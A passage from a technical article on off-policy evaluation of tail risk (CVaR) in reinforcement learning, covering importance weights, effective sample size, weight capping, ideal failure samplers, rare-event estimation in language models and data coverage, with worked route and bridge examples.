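The theorem also requires n to be at least a constant times w_max²/E[w²], where w_max is the largest weight an episode can have. In a smaller record, the explorer may never have produced the sequences with the largest weights. Any estimator's error then includes a term for how often the careful policy would follow those sequences. For the two routes, w_max²/E[w²] is 400/20 = 20. However, the proof for CVaR ends with a stricter condition, n ≥ w_max²/(8α²E[w²]), which requires 25,000 episodes, and the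 record has only 10,000.

On easy problems, the error can be much smaller than the worst-case bound. If the long route always returned 8, any record with a few long-route episodes would give the right CVaR. The proof also treats every complete sequence of states and actions as a separate option with its own returns, so an estimator can't use data from one sequence to judge another. In most real tasks, different episodes pass through the same states, and a method that uses this overlap can have a much smaller error than the bound.

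### Longer episodes

The per-step ratios multiply, so small differences between the policies build up quickly. Suppose the careful policy always picks one particular action in each state and the explorer picks that action half the time. Over ten steps, one episode in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches the careful policy throughout. It gets a weight of 1,024 and all others get zero. A record of 10,000 episodes contains about ten matching ones, and the chance that any of them falls in the worst 1% of the careful policy's returns is only about 10%. Over 20 steps, about one episode in a million matches.

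This growth also occurs with policies that randomise. Suppose each action is a number, such as a steering angle or an insulin dose, and both policies draw it from normal (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread. Their means differ by half a standard deviation in every state. The two distributions overlap so much that a single action is weak evidence of which policy chose it. By Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula for Gaussians, E[w²] for one step is e^0.25 ≈ 1.28, so a one-step record loses only 22% of its effective size. But E[w²] grows by this factor with every step. After 20 steps, it is e⁵ ≈ 148, and 10,000 episodes have an effective size of about 67. After 200 steps, E[w²] is e⁵⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²¹.

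The explorer's actions must also vary enough. The same formula gives an infinite E[w²] if the explorer's variance is half the risk-averse policy's or less, even when the means are equal. A risk-seeking explorer usually varies its actions more than the risk-averse policy does, but it may not once its choices have concentrated around a risky action.

### Average weights and typical weights

An analyst needs fewer episodes than the average squared weight of 5 × 10²¹ seems to imply, though still far too many to collect. The average of w² over the explorer's episodes, E[w²], equals the average of w over the episodes that the careful policy would produce. In long tasks, a few very unusual episodes with enormous weights raise this average far above the typical weight.

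The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, captures the typical weight instead. Here it is the average logarithm of the weight over the careful policy's episodes:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that the required number of episodes is roughly e^KL if log w stays fairly close to its average. With many more episodes than that, the average error is small. With many fewer, the weights wᵢ/n probably add up to much less than 1, their expected total. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't fix the estimate, because the record still lacks most of the episodes that the careful policy would typically produce.

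For the Gaussian policies, the KL divergence is 0.125 per step, half the exponent in E[w²]. The variance criterion therefore requires the square of the sample size that the KL criterion requires.

| Task | Variance criterion, E[w²] | KL criterion, e^KL |
|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 20 | 20 |
| Ten steps, explorer matches the careful action half the time | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 100 junctions, safe turn with probability 0.7 (careful) or 0.5 (explorer) | 2.8 million | 3,700 |
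| Gaussian policies, 20 steps | 148 | 12 |
| Gaussian policies, 200 steps | 5 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

The criteria agree in the first two rows because all the careful policy's episodes have the same weight. The third row is based on Chatterjee and Diaconis's example of counting successes in 100 coin flips, which gives the same weights as 100 independent turns.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. For the 200-step Gaussian policies, log w has a standard deviation of about 7, so the KL threshold could be off by a factor of about a thousand in either direction. Even the low end is tens of millions of episodes. In a record of 10,000 episodes, the weights wᵢ/n typically add up to about 0.001 instead of 1. This sum is less than α = 1%, so the VaR is undefined.

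A record long enough to estimate the middle of the return distribution may be much too short to estimate its tail. The explorer takes the long route in about one of every twenty episodes, so twenty episodes is about the minimum for learning anything about that route's usual return. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the careful policy's distribution with its distribution given that the event occurs. A disaster on the long route happens in 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001 of the explorer's episodes, so the threshold is 1/0.0001 = 10,000 episodes, exactly the length of the record. In the 20-step Gaussian task, a disaster with a probability of 0.002 that does not depend on the actions would raise the KL threshold from 12 to about 6,000 episodes, and the variance criterion would require 74,000.

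*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) develops this rare-event theory in more detail and shows that when the record is much shorter than the threshold, the estimated probability is usually well below the true one, because the episodes that account for most of the probability have not appeared. The estimate remains unbiased only because it is occasionally far too high. For example, with 1,000 of the explorer's episodes, the chance of recording no long-route disaster is about 90%, while one disaster would give an estimate of 2%, ten times the true probability.

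The variance and KL divergence criteria can give very different results. In an example from the same paper, the careful policy's actions have a variance of 1 and the explorer's have a variance of one half, with the same mean. The estimated probability of an action beyond some cutoff then has infinite variance, but the KL divergence is finite. In the paper's main application, rare events in physical systems with a little noise, the weights vary only moderately within the rare event, and both criteria give the same growth rate for the required sample size.

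Li and colleagues also point out that the KL theorem understates how quickly accuracy improves beyond the threshold. Its error bound falls only with the fourth root of the number of episodes, but the actual error falls with the square root whenever the variance is finite. Under this bound, getting the average relative error in the long route's chance of disaster below 10% would take 100 million episodes. About a million are enough, since they contain around 100 long-route disasters.

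### Capping the weights

Capping the weights, also called truncation, is a common way to stop a few episodes from dominating an estimate. Any weight above a limit M counts as M, which keeps the average squared weight at or below M. For the 20-step Gaussian policies, a cap of 100 reduces this average from 148 to about 22.

The cap lowers the weights of the episodes most characteristic of the careful policy, since a large weight means the careful policy was much more likely than the explorer to produce that episode. With the cap of 100, the weights wᵢ/n add up to only about 0.9 on average. The missing probability, about 0.1, is ten times the 1% tail that the analyst wants to measure.

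Capping can make the careful policy look safer or more dangerous, depending on how the analyst estimates F. Suppose the two-route record contains 500 long-route episodes with one disaster, and the analyst caps the weights at 10 instead of using the correct value of 20.

| Method | Estimated chance of disaster | Estimated CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.002 | −13.6 |
| Cap of 10, estimating F directly | 0.001 | −2.8 |
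| Cap of 10, estimating 1 − F | 0.501 | −100 |
| Cap of 10, self-normalised | 0.002 | −13.6 |

Estimating F directly counts the disaster at half its proper weight, so the CVaR is too high. Capping always biases this estimate toward optimism, because it can only lower the estimated probability of each bad return. Estimating 1 − F has the opposite bias, because it assigns all the missing probability, here half of all episodes, to the worst return. With plain weights, estimating F directly has the lower variance in the tail, but capping makes it too optimistic.

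Self-normalisation cancels the effect of the cap here only because all long-route episodes have the same weight. In the earlier example with three junctions, the careful policy makes three safe turns in 72.9% of episodes, each with a weight of about 5.8. Capping the weights at 2 and self-normalising them reduces the estimated share of these episodes to 48%, and raises the share with at least one risky turn from 27% to 52%. If disasters happen only in episodes with a risky turn, and are equally likely in all of them, their estimated chance nearly doubles. If they happen only in episodes with three safe turns, it falls by a third. Capping moves the estimate towards the explorer's results, so its effect on the tail depends on which policy's typical episodes are more dangerous.

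The cap also raises the effective sample size from about 2,270 to about 4,120 for 10,000 episodes at the three junctions, although the estimate now describes a different mixture of episodes. Occasionally following the careful policy while collecting data limits the weights without this bias.

### What a good effective sample size can hide

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, which depend only on the actions. The two-route record has an effective sample size of 500 whether it contains no long-route disasters or four, so an analyst cannot tell from the weights that disasters are missing. More overlap between the policies would not fully solve this. Even if the careful policy had collected the data, Li and colleagues' threshold for a disaster with probability P would be 1/P episodes, or 500 for the long route.

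An estimate's variance, which many analysts calculate from the same record to judge the estimate, can also be misleading. Chatterjee and Diaconis tested this with the 100 coin flips from the table, using records of up to a million samples. They estimated the total probability, which is 1, so they could calculate the actual error. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, falsely indicating that the estimate had converged. Before any of the large weights appear, the recorded weights are all small and so is their estimated variance.

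Chatterjee and Diaconis propose instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over simulated records, and suggest 1% as a possible threshold. This check detected the problem in the coin-flip example, but they also give a case where it fails. Suppose an explorer chooses evenly among a million options, and the careful policy picks one of them half the time. A record of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of missing that option. All the recorded weights are then one half, so the largest share is 0.01% and the effective sample size is the full 10,000. The only warning is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1.

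For tail estimates, even that warning can be too small to notice. Suppose the careful policy takes a detour in 2% of episodes, and half of those episodes return −100. All other episodes return 8. The explorer takes the detour in only 0.01% of episodes, so each detour episode has a weight of 200 and every other episode has a weight of 0.98. Returns of −100 make up exactly 1% of the careful policy's episodes, so its true CVaR is −100.

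A record of 10,000 episodes contains one detour on average, but 37% of records contain none. In those records, the effective sample size is again 10,000 and the average weight is 0.98, within one standard deviation of 1 for a record of this length. With one detour, the effective sample size is about 2,000, still four times that of the two-route record. About 61% of all records contain no disaster, and their estimated CVaR is 8.

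## When bold data help and when they do not

Observing enough rare failures at their natural rate would take far too many runs, so analysts in rare-event simulation sample from a distribution in which failures are common, then correct for this with importance weights. A bold explorer also fails often, so its data can help estimate a careful policy's tail, but only if its failures include the kinds that the careful policy would have.

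### The ideal sampler

Suppose an analyst wants to know the probability μ that an episode of the careful policy fails, and can draw episodes from any distribution. Let P_π(τ) be the probability of an episode τ under the careful policy and Q(τ) its probability under the sampler. Each failed episode contributes its weight, w = P_π(τ)/Q(τ), and every other episode contributes zero. The average contribution estimates μ. This estimate has no variance at all if every episode contributes the same amount, which must then be μ itself. So every sampled episode has to be a failure with a weight of exactly μ, which gives

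$$Q^*(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau\text{ fails}\}}{\mu}$$

This sampler produces only failures, in the same proportions as the careful policy. If 30% of the careful policy's failures are collisions, so are 30% of the sampler's. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) states the same result for systems that act step by step.

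For CVaR at a known cutoff ν, the only random part of the weighted estimate given earlier is the average of w(ν − R)⁺. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, use this weighted estimate in their tutorial on the subject. The same argument applies, so w(ν − R)⁺ should be the same for every episode:

$$Q^*(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)\,(\nu - R(\tau))^+}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\nu - R)^+\big]}$$

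The ideal sampler for CVaR therefore oversamples the worst episodes most, relative to the careful policy. It oversamples an episode that ends 100 points below the cutoff ten times as much as one that ends 10 points below it.

Nobody can build either sampler exactly, because the denominators are the quantities the analyst is trying to estimate. The cutoff is usually unknown too, and the ideal CVaR sampler is bad at locating it because it rarely produces returns just below ν. A small error in the cutoff has little effect on the CVaR estimate, since the CVaR formula is at its maximum at the true cutoff and almost flat around it. Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation*, estimate the cutoff and the CVaR from the same samples. For smooth distributions and samples that are not reweighted, they report that the CVaR estimate has a large-sample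 variance of Var[(ν − R)⁺]/(α²n), the same as if the cutoff had been known in advance.

A sampler designed for failure probabilities often also works for CVaR. Hult and Svensson (2009) prove this in *Efficient Calculation of Risk Measures by Importance Sampling*, under certain conditions, for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes are relatively common. They describe the aim as getting many samples in the tail, with small weights. A good sampler can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy. In Deo and Murthy's tutorial, that number grows roughly in proportion to 1/α with ordinary sampling, so moving from the worst 1% to the worst 0.01% takes about 100 times as many samples. With a good sampler, it grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/α.

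These results assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the random inputs and can run the simulation on any input. Some methods also assume that moderately bad outcomes resemble terrible ones. Deo and Murthy's 2021 method, for example, stretches samples from the moderately bad region into the far tail. In the two-route example, it would have no moderately bad samples to stretch, because no return lies between 8 and −100.

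A sampler that produces mostly failures also changes which estimator is safe to use. With the ideal failure sampler, every weight equals μ, the true failure probability, so self-normalising the weights gives an estimated failure probability of 1. The analyst has to use unnormalised weights and estimate F directly.

### A bridge that both policies can cross

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a road or a bridge. The road always returns 8. The bridge returns 10 if the crossing succeeds, but 10% of crossings fail and return −100. The careful policy crosses the bridge in 0.1% of episodes, and the explorer crosses it in 50%.

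The careful policy's chance of disaster is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. It averages one disaster in 10,000 of its own episodes, and 37% of such records contain none. The explorer has about 500 disasters in 10,000 episodes, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0001. The number of disasters has a standard deviation of about 22, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 4%. The careful policy would need about 5.3 million episodes of its own to match that accuracy.

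The CVaR estimate improves just as much. The true CVaR over the worst 1% of episodes is 6.92. The estimate from the explorer's record has a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with about 1.08 for a record of the same length collected by the careful policy.

The explorer in the two-route example has almost the same rate of disasters, yet its data are far less useful.

| | Two routes | Bridge |
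|---|---|---|
| Share of explorer's episodes ending in disaster | 4.76% | 5% |
| Careful policy's chance of disaster | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of a disaster that the careful policy could have had | 20 | 0.002 |
| Number of such disasters expected in 10,000 explorer episodes | 1 | 500 |
| Disasters expected in 10,000 careful episodes | 20 | 1 |
| Relative error of estimated chance, explorer's data | 100% | 4.4% |
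| Relative error of estimated chance, careful policy's data | 22% | 100% |

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula that separates the two causes of error:

$$(\text{relative error})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right)$$

Here r is the share of the sampler's episodes that fail, and χ² measures how much its mix of failures differs from the careful policy's, with zero meaning the two are identical. For the bridge, the first term is 19 and the second is zero, which gives the 4.4% above. For the two routes, the first term is 20, but the second is about 9,980 because nearly all of the explorer's failures happen on a route the careful policy never takes.

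When failures are rare, bold data are better than the careful policy's own data if w̄, the average of the weight w over the careful policy's failures, is below 1. An estimate from n of the explorer's episodes has a variance of about μw̄/n, compared with about μ/n for n of the careful policy's own episodes, whose weights are all 1. Each explorer episode is therefore worth about 1/w̄ careful ones. For the bridge, w̄ is 0.002, so one explorer episode is worth about 500 careful ones. For the two routes, w̄ is 20, so one explorer episode is worth about a twentieth of a careful one. The same test applies to CVaR if each failure counts toward the average in proportion to the square of its shortfall below the cutoff.

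Bold data help when the explorer often fails in the same ways as the careful policy and reaches those failures by the same path. The overall effective sample size does not measure this. For the bridge, it is only about 5,000 out of 10,000 because the explorer takes the road half as often as the careful policy. This loss affects estimates of the middle of the return distribution but hardly affects those of the tail.

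### Rare choices and rare circumstances

The explorer's advantage at the bridge depends on why the careful policy rarely crosses. In the example, crossing is a rare choice, and the explorer makes it 500 times as often. Suppose instead that the careful policy crosses only when the road is closed, which happens in 0.1% of episodes, while the explorer crosses half the time whether or not the road is open. The careful policy's chance of disaster is still 0.0001. But nearly all the explorer's disasters now happen while the road is open, when the careful policy would not have crossed, so they have a weight of zero. The explorer's 10,000 episodes contain an average of half a disaster with the road closed, each with a weight of 2, so its data are now half as useful as the careful policy's own. If the bridge is equally dangerous whether or not the road is open, the other disasters are informative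 too, but using them requires a model of the bridge.

An explorer can make rare choices more often, but it cannot make rare circumstances more common. For example, no policy can raise the long route's 0.2% chance of disaster.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, derive the best sampler for a tester who can choose only the starting condition x of each episode and must leave the remaining randomness to chance. If f(x) is the agent's probability of failing from x and p(x) is how often x occurs naturally, the best sampling distribution is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Because of the square root, a start that is 100 times as likely to end in failure as another should be oversampled only 10 times as much.

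The same calculation works for a single choice of action, with the careful policy's probabilities in place of p(x). In the two-route example, the best explorer always takes the long route, as the careful policy does. At the bridge, the best explorer always crosses, which would reduce the error from 4.4% to 3.0%. An explorer that crosses half the time is thus close to the best possible.

In a simulator, a tester can change the circumstances. Delecki and colleagues change the random disturbances at each step, such as a push or a sensor error, without changing the tested system. An episode's weight is again a product of ratios, now for the disturbances instead of the actions. One of their tests uses a pendulum balanced upright, which fails if it tilts too far either way. In 200 simulations each, ordinary sampling produced no failures, while the trained sampler produced failures in both directions.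 They note that methods that search for individual failures tend to find one, such as the most likely, and miss the others.

### Learning where strong agents fail from weaker ones

Uesato and colleagues tested whether data from agents that fail often can help evaluate an agent that rarely fails. In their two simulated tasks, a car failed if it hit a wall and a humanoid robot failed if it fell. After almost 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell once every 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random test episodes would have had a 7% chance of containing no falls.

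Too few failures occur at that rate to learn what causes them. So Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition, which was the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid. They used episodes from earlier in the same agent's training, when it failed more often. They then ran the finished agent mostly from starts with a high predicted chance of failure, and reweighted the results to estimate its natural failure rate.

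| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided testing found failures with about 200 times fewer episodes for the car and about 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. It estimated the failure rate with only about 14 times fewer episodes for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. The savings were smaller because a good estimate requires sampling every kind of failure in reasonable proportion, while finding a failure requires only one weak spot.

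The network has to predict which starts are more dangerous than others, but its predicted failure rates don't have to be accurate. If they are all too high by the same factor, the sampler is unchanged. The network can't identify the more dangerous starts if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the weaker agents'. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which retested the agent on starts that had caused failures in training. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of those starts produced a failure, although the agent still fell from other starts.

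These results are encouraging for bold data, but the finished agent ran every test episode. The weaker agents' data only helped decide where to test it. An analyst who has only a record of the explorer's episodes can't run the careful policy from the dangerous starts.

### Oversampling hard conditions in training

Greenberg and colleagues used a similar idea to train risk-averse policies. Their 2022 paper introduced both the Guarded Maze and a sampler that makes difficult conditions more common during training. In the maze, the sampler adjusts how often the guard appears and how much the guard demands. It starts from the natural conditions and shifts towards those that led to the worst returns, repeating this as the policy changes. The agent doesn't observe the shift, and importance weights correct for it.

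They prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction α of episodes would reduce the variance of the learning signal to at most α times its usual value. For α = 1%, that is at least a hundredfold reduction. Their sampler achieves less, because it controls only some of the randomness and can sample only from a limited family of distributions.

In the maze, with α = 5%, a learner that used oversampling alone still discarded the successful episodes and never learned the long path. Greenberg and colleagues therefore also started training with the average over all episodes and gradually narrowed it to the worst 5%. This change alone led the agent to the risky short path, but with oversampling added, the agent learned the long path.

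They also tested the method on a driving task with α = 1%. The agent's car had to follow an erratic leader for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader had a 0.2% chance of braking hard, so about 4% of episodes naturally included an emergency stop. The sampler made turns and hard braking more common until the average return in the sampled episodes was close to the CVaR under natural conditions. The trained agent kept a greater distance from the leader and reduced the CVaR of its costs by 28% compared with the baselines.

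Greenberg and colleagues drew 20% of each batch from the natural conditions to keep the sampler from specialising too much, in case the dangerous conditions changed as the agent learned. They also limited all weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. These limits may be acceptable in training, where the aim is a better policy, but they would bias the estimated tail in evaluation. Like guided testing, the method requires control over the environment.

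### Failure rates down to one in a billion

In language models, a changed policy can come much closer to the ideal sampler. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. For a fixed prompt, all the randomness comes from sampling these tokens, so every rare output is a rare sequence of tokens that another policy could make common.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rare outputs by sampling from a copy of the model that was more prone to produce them. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most cases, the event was a particular token appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens. Such events are usually harmless, but the estimates for them can be checked, which is usually not possible for real failures. The true probability of the token appearing can be calculated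 precisely, even at 10⁻⁹, by adding up the probabilities that the model gives it at each step of ordinary runs.

The table shows how many samples were needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability on GPT-2 Small. The last column includes the compute used to make the copy.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples from the copy | Overall saving in computation |
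|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| One token, within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in a set order, within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |

The first two rows are averages over ten events each, and the last two show the rarest event of their type. For one-token events in this range of probabilities, the average saving in computation stayed above 800-fold even when Yang and colleagues required more accuracy. They also tried a fixed budget of 128 samples on 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. On average, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 (1.17 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. With 128 ordinary samples, the estimate would almost always have been zero. The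 method was not worthwhile for more common events. For three-token events with a probability of 10⁻⁴ or more, making the copy took more computation than it saved.

Three tokens can appear in six orders, and the copy has to produce all six in about the right proportions. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason the any-order events were harder. Real failures can probably happen in many more than six ways.

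Yang and colleagues mainly warn about failure paths that the copy rarely follows. A copy can produce plenty of failures by concentrating on the easiest ones, but the others then have enormous weights and hardly ever appear in the sample, so the estimate is usually too low. When Yang and colleagues did too little to prevent this, the copy collapsed onto a few paths and the estimated probabilities were severely low. The weights in the sample may still look healthy, but they caution that healthy weights don't guarantee that the copy covers the paths missing from the sample.

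The bridge example shows how convincing such an estimate can look. Suppose the careful policy also takes a mountain pass in 0.1% of episodes, again with a 10% chance of disaster, so its total chance of disaster is 0.0002. The explorer still crosses the bridge half the time but takes the pass only once in 100,000 episodes. As a result, 99% of records of 10,000 episodes contain no disaster on the pass. The estimate is then about 0.0001, half the true value, with an apparent error of 4%. All of the roughly 500 recorded disasters have a weight of 0.002, so w̄ also appears to be 0.002. Its true value is 50, because half of the careful policy's disasters happen on the pass, where the weight is 100. In the other 1% of records, a single disaster on the pass raises the estimate to about 0.01, 50 times too high.

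Squared relative error, a common score for estimators, makes such misses look minor. It can never exceed 1 for an estimate that is too low, even an estimate of zero, but it is 81 for an estimate ten times too high. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, this score improved most for an event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, even though the estimates for that event were among the worst and mostly too low. They instead measured errors in orders of magnitude and counted an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong. That seems the better choice for judging safety, where an estimate that is too low gives false reassurance.

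### Why a reward-seeking explorer is a poor failure sampler

The samplers above were all designed to produce the tested agent's own failures. The ideal sampler chooses an episode in proportion to both its probability under the careful policy and how far its return falls below the cutoff. An explorer that seeks high reward takes neither into account, so it resembles the ideal sampler only by luck.

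Even when the explorer often has the right kind of disaster, its actions in the rest of the episode may not match the careful policy's. Suppose reaching the bridge takes ten steps, and the explorer matches the careful policy's action half the time, as in the earlier ten-step task. A disaster on the bridge then has a weight of 0.002 × 1,024 ≈ 2, so the ten steps cancel the explorer's 500-fold advantage and leave its data about half as useful as the careful policy's own. If the ten steps come after the disaster instead, the analyst can leave them out of the weight when estimating the disaster's probability, because they can't affect whether it happens.

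The explorer's failures also change as it learns. Disasters usually reduce reward, so an explorer optimistic about unfamiliar actions tries the dangerous ones early and then avoids them. The drop in bad outcomes that Keramati and colleagues saw during training is good for patients, but it leaves fewer failures to learn from. Early episodes may contain more failures, as the weaker agents' episodes did in the driving and humanoid tests, but the early explorer may also behave less like the careful policy.

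A risk-seeking explorer keeps taking only the risks that offer a high reward. It crosses the bridge because a successful crossing returns 10, compared with 8 for the road. If a successful crossing returned 6, the best half of the bridge's returns would average 6, and the explorer would have no reason to cross. Suppose it then crossed only by accident, once in 100,000 episodes. The careful policy would still cross in 0.1% of episodes and have a disaster in one of every 10,000, but the explorer would need about a million episodes to record one. Its data are most informative about dangers that offer a high reward, which a careful policy has usually learned to avoid. The careful policy's remaining failures may well come from dangers that offer no reward, which the explorer seldom records.

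## States the explorer hardly visited

A record can contain little or nothing about an action that matters to the careful policy, for one of three reasons. The explorer may have chosen the action rarely, like the long route, which appears in about 500 of 10,000 episodes. It may have been able to choose the action but never happened to. For example, an action with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is missing from 90% of records of 10,000 episodes. Or its policy may have given the action zero probability, so even a longer record would not contain it.

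If the explorer has a low but nonzero probability of taking an action, more data will eventually fill the gap. If the probability is zero, the analyst needs a different explorer or an extra assumption. When the action never appears in the data, the analyst has to examine the explorer's policy to distinguish these cases, because logged probabilities normally cover only the actions the explorer took. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of this problem across several sciences, warn against confusing the two. Capping the weights can steady an estimate, but it can't recover information missing from the data. Treating a rare action as impossible, on the other hand, discards usable data.

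The more trips the explorer makes on the long route without a disaster, the stronger the evidence that the route is safe. If each trip ends in disaster with probability p, the chance of k trips without one is (1 − p)ᵏ. Any p for which this chance is at least 5% remains plausible, so p could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Long-route trips, all without disaster | Highest plausible chance of disaster | CVaR at that chance, worst 1% |
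|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −100 |
| 20 | 13.9% | −100 |
| 300 | 0.99% | −99.3 |
| 500 | 0.6% | −56.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 1.5 |

With no trips, the data are consistent with any probability of disaster, so the absence of recorded disasters is not evidence of safety. Ruling out even the worst possible CVaR takes about 300 trips without a disaster.

### Explorers that leave nothing to chance

An explorer that always takes the action with the highest optimistic score gives every other action a probability of 0. In the two-route example, an explorer that scores each route by its best half of returns always takes the short route, so the careful policy's importance weight on the long route would be 1/0. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes that this ratio can be infinite when the data-collecting policy lacks randomness. The explorer also collects no data on the states that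 the untaken action leads to.

The problem is less severe if the explorer adds a bonus for uncertainty, because it will then try the long route until the bonus has shrunk so much that it prefers the short route. Averaging the action probabilities over all versions of the explorer, the remedy described earlier, then gives the long route a positive probability. But the explorer might make only 20 such trips, and there is a 96% chance that none of them would include a disaster. The number of trips also depends on their results. A disaster on the second trip could stop the explorer from trying the long route again, and half of the recorded long-route trips would then be disasters.

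### Coverage for one policy

Coverage describes how often the explorer visited the states and actions that the careful policy uses, relative to how often the careful policy uses them. The simplest measure is the largest ratio of the two visit frequencies,

$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)}$$

where d(s, a) is the share of a policy's steps spent taking action a in state s. For the two routes, the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20 for the long route and 0/0.95 = 0 for the short one, so C = 20. A ratio of 1 everywhere would mean that the explorer behaved just like the careful policy, and an infinite ratio means missing support.

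Actions the careful policy never takes do not affect the maximum. If there were also a ferry that neither policy took, the data would contain nothing about it, but C would still be 20 and the evaluation would be just as accurate. Finding the best of all possible policies would require data on the ferry too. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* calls these two requirements single-policy and all-policy coverage.

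A method based on visit frequencies can require much less of the explorer's data than importance sampling over whole episodes. Importance sampling needs the explorer to have produced the careful policy's complete sequences of actions, whereas the visit-frequency method needs only the individual states and actions. In the earlier ten-step task, the explorer matched the careful policy's action half the time, so each matching episode had a weight of 1,024. If the actions don't affect which state comes next, each state-action ratio is only 2.

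This advantage disappears if a single wrong action takes the explorer off the careful policy's path permanently. The explorer then reaches the last state on that path in one of 512 episodes and picks the right action there half the time, so the ratio is 1,024 again. Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023), in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, tested their method in a 20-step environment of this kind, but they generated data evenly from the good and bad states at every step. A policy exploring by choosing at random between two actions would be in the good state at the last step only once in about 524,000 episodes.

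Recent theory relaxes the requirement further when the analyst knows something about how returns vary. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, study tasks where the expected return is a linear function of known features. For a single decision, coverage becomes

$$C_{\text{lin}} = \phi_\pi^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\phi_\pi$$

where φ_π is the average feature vector under the careful policy and Σ is the average of φφᵀ in the data. Suppose an explorer gives a drug at doses 0 and 2, half the time each, and the careful policy always gives dose 1. The frequency ratio is infinite. If the expected return is a straight line in the dose, the features are (1, dose) and C_lin is exactly 1. The explorer's data are then about as good for estimating the mean as the careful policy's own. Amortila and colleagues extend this kind of measure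 to longer tasks, assuming only that the careful policy's expected future return is linear in the features. Earlier analyses usually assumed more about how the environment changes from step to step.

### Enough for the mean but not for the tail

The drug example also shows that coverage can be enough to estimate the mean but not the tail. Suppose dose 0 always returns 6 and dose 2 always returns 8, so the straight line gives dose 1 a mean of 7. Dose 1 might return 7 every time, or it might return −100 in 1% of cases and about 8.08 in the rest, which has the same mean. The CVaR over the worst 1% is 7 in the first case and −100 in the second, and no amount of data from doses 0 and 2 could distinguish them. The analyst would have to assume that the whole return distribution follows a known pattern, which is a much stronger assumption than a straight line for its mean.

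Even without such assumptions, a rarely visited state can barely affect the mean yet determine the whole tail. Suppose the careful policy meets an icy stretch of road in 1% of episodes, and every other episode returns 8. If the explorer recorded nothing about ice, returns there could be anywhere from −100 to 8. The mean would then be between 6.92 and 8, but the CVaR could be anywhere from −100 to 8. In general, if the careful policy reaches a poorly covered region with probability u, errors there can change the mean by at most uD, where D is again the range of possible returns. They can change the CVaR by up to uD/α, or by D if u exceeds α.

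Theory developed for the mean can neglect states the explorer hardly visited. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that an estimate of the mean can improve at the usual rate even when the visit ratio has no upper limit, as long as its average square is finite and the estimator truncates the ratio. On the icy stretch, truncation would reduce the weight of the episodes that make up the worst 1%.

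Learning the whole return distribution doesn't remove the difficulty. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the uncertainty of an estimated return quantile grows as the probability density around it falls, so it tends to be greatest in the tails. In Wu and colleagues' 20-step test, the best method's estimated distribution at the first step still misplaced about 4% of the probability, which is a good fit overall but four times the size of a 1% tail.

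### Reweighting visits instead of episodes

For the mean return, visit frequencies can replace episode weights altogether. The mean is a sum over steps, so an analyst can weight each recorded reward by how much more often the careful policy reaches that state and action at that step:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_\beta\!\left[\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d_h^{\beta}(s_h,a_h)}\;r_h\right]$$

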